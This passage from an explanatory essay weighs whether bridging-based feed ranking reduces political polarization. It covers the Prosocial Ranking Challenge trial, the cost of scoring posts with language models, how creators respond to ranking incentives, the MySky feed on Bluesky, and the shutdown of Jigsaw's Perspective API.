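Companies have recently moved away from this kind of responsibility. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how platforms since 2024 have cut moderation staff, loosened their content rules and dismantled trust and safety teams. Regulation has grown over the same period, and legal pressure can get platforms to change. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when it faced the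 attorneys general of almost every American state.

But governments may not ask for bridging. Australia's government has moved to make chronological feeds the default, and Hutchinson (2026) suggests in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that other countries could treat this as a test of the idea. Under such a rule, a bridging feed would presumably reach only people who switched it on, and very few people change their settings.

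The cost of scoring posts is a weaker reason to refuse. A platform has to predict engagement separately for each reader, but a post's score for constructive tone is the same for everyone, so the platform can calculate it once. Suppose a platform receives 100 million posts a day and a language model reads 500 tokens (word fragments) for each, including its instructions. At 15 cents per million tokens, the launch price of the small OpenAI model that Diverse Approval used, the bill is:

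100 million × 500 × $0.15 / 1 million = $7,500 a day

That is about $2.7 million a year, which a large platform could easily afford. Video would cost more, and paying engineers to maintain the system would add to the total. The cost matters much more for a small independent service.

### Would a full rollout work better than the trial?

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* predicts a larger reduction in polarization if a platform gave everyone such a feed. The paper gives three reasons, based on effects the trial did not measure: the new feed would reach phones, less polarized people would share less polarizing posts, and creators would adapt to what the ranking rewards.

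Suppose participants spent 60% of their social media time on a computer, roughly the share that people reported in the earlier experiment with toxic posts, and the other 40% on phones. If the effect grows in proportion to exposure, changing the feeds on phones as well would raise it from 1.5 points to 1.5 / 0.6 = 2.5 points.

However, the benefit may not grow in proportion to the change in what people see. In the experiments on X by Piccardi and colleagues, a 91% cut in exposure to hostile posts and a 23% increase had effects of about the same size. If people dislike the new feed on a computer, they will probably dislike it on a phone too, so a company that extends it to phones can't count on getting more of the benefit without further reducing the time people spend on Facebook.

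The second effect would spread from person to person. The team cites related experiments in which less polarized people liked and shared less polarizing content. The browser experiment that hid toxic posts points the same way, since people who saw less toxicity also wrote less of it. Their friends would then see calmer posts, and write calmer ones in turn. If each change in people's feelings passes on a fraction r of itself in this way, the total effect is:

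total effect = direct effect / (1 − r)

With a direct effect of 1.5 points, if r is 0.2 the total is about 1.9 points, and if r is 0.5 it is 3 points. Nobody knows what r is. It could be close to zero, because people may write more politely without feeling warmer toward the other party, and because much of what people see comes from large accounts rather than friends.

The trial team collected 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote, and could use them to check whether people with new feeds wrote less hostile ones.

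### Creators follow the reward

The team thinks the effect on creators could be even larger, which fits Ovadya's argument that people write what a ranking system rewards. In a paper on misinformation, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) similarly argues that ranking gradually changes what is available for everyone to read.

There is evidence that creators respond in this way, at least when platforms reward anger. In 2018 Facebook began giving more weight to comments and reshares. According to internal documents described by The Wall Street Journal (2021) in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, publishers and political parties shifted their posts toward outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. The figure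 is self-reported, and parties have other reasons to attack each other, but the party had no obvious reason to invent it.

Creators might not become more constructive if only one platform rewarded it, because many of them post the same thing in several places. Suppose a politician can write an angry or a calm version of a post for five equally large platforms, one of which has a bridging feed. On each of the four ordinary platforms, the angry version gets 100,000 views and the calm one 60,000. On the platform with the bridging feed, the angry version gets 40,000 and the calm one 100,000. The angry version still gets more views in total, 440,000 compared with 340,000.

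| Platforms with a bridging feed | Total views, angry version | Total views, calm version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| One | 440,000 | 340,000 |
| Two | 380,000 | 380,000 |
| Three | 320,000 | 420,000 |

With these invented numbers, the politician has no reason to tone down her posts until more than two platforms have changed. She could also write a different version for each platform, which takes very little effort with AI. Then a single platform could improve the posts on its own site without changing what she writes elsewhere.

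The way a platform learns also affects what creators do. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2023) modelled creators competing for recommendations from a platform that learns from experience whom to recommend. Under standard learning methods, creators' effort fell toward zero in the long run, because the platform adjusted its recommendations more and more slowly and good work had less and less effect on future recommendations. The researchers also designed learning methods that reward effort. Their model is about quality in general, not bridging, but it suggests that a platform could choose the right thing to reward and still give creators too little reason to produce it.

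### How the effect could shrink

Creators might learn to sound constructive without being constructive. For example, a post might say, "As a mother, I respect families who disagree with me, and I'm honestly curious why their party wants our children to be less safe." This is an attack, but it has a personal story, respect and curiosity, three of the six qualities that the Jigsaw rankers rewarded. A campaign could ask a language model for fifty versions of the same attack and post whichever one scored highest. This might do some good, since polite attacks are probably less infuriating than rude ones, but less than the scores suggested.

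A platform that ranked posts with a classifier, and then used the same classifier to measure how constructive its feed had become, could easily miss the classifier's errors. Hartmann and colleagues describe how AI developers used Jigsaw's Perspective API, the service behind two of the trial's rankers, both to filter their models' training text and to grade the finished models. Any error in Perspective affected both the training and the test, so the test couldn't reveal it. To avoid this problem, a platform would need to ask readers how they felt about the other party.

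Scores based on people's reactions are vulnerable to organized voting, as Community Notes has shown. People would have more to gain from manipulating a feed, because a high place in it can sell products or win over voters, while a note can only correct someone else's post. Scoring the text itself prevents fake votes but makes clever wording more valuable, so a platform might do best to require evidence from both the reactions and the text.

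Some users would also leave, and their departure could make a feed look more successful than it was. Suppose a platform has 100 users. Ten have a thermometer gap of 80 points and the rest have a gap of 36, so the average is 40.4. If five of the most polarized users leave, the average falls to 38.3. That drop of 2.1 points is larger than the trial's effect, even though nobody's feelings have changed. The five who left may end up somewhere with fewer people to contradict them.

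Of the team's three reasons, only the one about phones makes a larger effect seem likely, and only if phone users react like the trial's participants. Creators could make the effect larger or smaller. To measure the combined effect, a platform would have to change the feed for whole communities, so that writers and readers were under the same rules. Reddit could do this fairly easily by randomly assigning some of its discussion groups to the new ranking and comparing them with the rest.

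### Feeds that people can choose

Several members of the trial's team started GreenEarth, which builds open-source recommender software for Bluesky and other apps on the AT Protocol, a shared technical standard for social networks. Anyone can run a feed on this protocol, and people can select it in their usual app, so the team can offer such feeds without waiting for a large platform to agree.

The project's own feed is now called MySky. Stray (2026) says in *GreenEarth is now MySky* that the old name was a pun on Bluesky, but most people thought the feed was about climate change. The project is based at UC Berkeley and Georgetown University, and the feed had more than 60,000 daily users by late August 2026.

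MySky collects posts from several sources and scores each one for how likely the reader is to engage with it and how constructive it is. By default, 30% of the posts come from accounts the reader follows and 20% from posts those accounts liked. Another 25% come from authors and topics the reader has liked before, and the last 25% are popular across the network. The two scores have equal weight:

score = 0.5 × engagement + 0.5 × constructiveness

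The feed then penalizes repeated authors and topics. Readers can change all these settings, and a panel shows why each post appeared. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a post with 0.9 for engagement and 0.1 for constructiveness ties with one with 0.5 for each, so a provocative enough post can still rank well.

*Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that "constructive" covers more than politeness. Anger and strong disagreement can both count if they help people relate across a difference. This partly answers the worry about silencing justified anger, provided that the software can recognize when anger helps in this way.

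The evidence that MySky's feed is beneficial comes from the trial. In AT Protocol's *MySky*, Stray writes that the trial showed bridging feeds "measurably reduce affective polarization". That claim is too strong because the results for the two Jigsaw rankers were so uncertain. The trial also didn't test MySky's formula, since neither Jigsaw ranker included engagement in its score. MySky does not appear to have published a test of how its feed affects people's attitudes.

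MySky's users chose to use it, and they are on a network that leans left, so a constructive feed there may mostly improve how people on the same side talk to each other. DiResta and Kramer's article describes expanding to other platforms as a way to reach more diverse communities. Expansion would also make MySky a better test of bridging.

MySky is one of several feeds that people can choose. Another, the For You feed on Bluesky, had about 72,000 daily users in spring 2026. Its anonymous builder, Spacecowboy, explains in *serving the for you feed* that it finds users whose likes overlap with yours and recommends other posts they liked recently. It doesn't try to bridge divides. It runs on a gaming computer in the builder's living room for about $30 a month, not counting the computer. MySky analyzes and indexes every post on the network, which costs thousands of dollars a month, so Stray's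 team lets other developers use its system instead of building their own.

About a million people like something on Bluesky each day, so For You and MySky each reach at most about 7% of the network's active users. That is a large share for a feed that people have to find and select themselves, but it suggests that a voluntary feed is far from changing what politicians write.

Feed builders on open networks still have an incentive to pursue engagement. Graze, a company that helps people build Bluesky feeds, says its own figures show that likes, reposts and replies rose two- to sixfold when it personalized feeds using people's past likes, compared with unpersonalized feeds from the same sources. Builders who want a popular feed therefore have a reason to use that software, whether or not it reduces hostility.

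Choosing a feed may soon take less effort. The Next Web (2026) describes Attie, an app that turns a plain-language description into a working feed. It was invitation-only when it launched in March 2026. MySky also plans to let people describe their ideal feed in their own words. People could use these tools to ask for thoughtful posts from the other party, or for posts that make the other party look stupid.

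These feeds have a large advantage for research over the trial's browser extension because they also work on phones. Their builders can run experiments without anyone's permission. Spacecowboy tested one change for more than a month and found that users pressed "show less like this" 5.2% less often in total. A similar experiment on MySky could randomly vary the weight given to constructiveness and survey users about their political opponents. *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* (Stray, 2026) commits the project to open science and invites other platforms to "steal our algorithm", which they would have a much better reason to do after such an experiment.

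### The end of the Perspective API

The two Jigsaw rankers will soon be impossible to run in their original form. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it will shut down the Perspective API after 31 December 2026 and won't offer direct help with moving to another tool. It attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate tool of this kind.

A platform can manage without the classifiers used in Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, because a current language model can judge whether a post is respectful or insulting when given a written description of those qualities. Losing them matters more to anyone who wants to repeat the trial. The algorithm had one of the two clearest effects on polarization, and a new version would need different classifiers. If the new version failed to reduce polarization, nobody could tell whether the first result was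 due to chance or the new classifiers were worse.

Perspective was an unreliable standard even while it was running. Jigsaw retrained it without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a well-known set of texts with a later version and found 49% fewer classified as toxic. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. If that limit applied in the trial, an insult at the end of a long post would not have affected the post's score.

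Hartmann and colleagues reviewed the main substitutes for the toxicity scores and found none with both fixed versions and a clear definition of what it measures. Detoxify, an open-source tool, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so its scores reflect much the same definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did. Tools such as Llama Guard are more flexible because users can write their own definition, but two researchers may then measure different things under the same name.

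The researchers have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 public datasets, so that anyone building a replacement can check it against those scores. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models, which would solve most of the problem for future trials if the release included the bridging classifiers.

### What will happen to the trial's data?

The trial's team has promised to release its data, which would let other researchers examine what the rankers did. The data include 196 million posts and comments from participants' feeds, the posts and comments that participants wrote, and records of 84 million actions such as likes and shares. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge announcement says the team will first finish its planned papers, then carefully anonymize and publish the data, but it gives no date.

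The trial's data will be difficult to anonymize. Removing the name from a public post does little if anyone can find the author by searching for the text. Many of the Facebook posts also came from participants' friends, who never agreed to take part. Hartmann and colleagues avoided a similar problem by publishing scores and record IDs without the texts. The trial's team could do the same for public posts, but other researchers would have to retrieve the originals, and some will have disappeared. For private posts, the team could publish only scores, or let approved researchers work with the texts on a secure computer.
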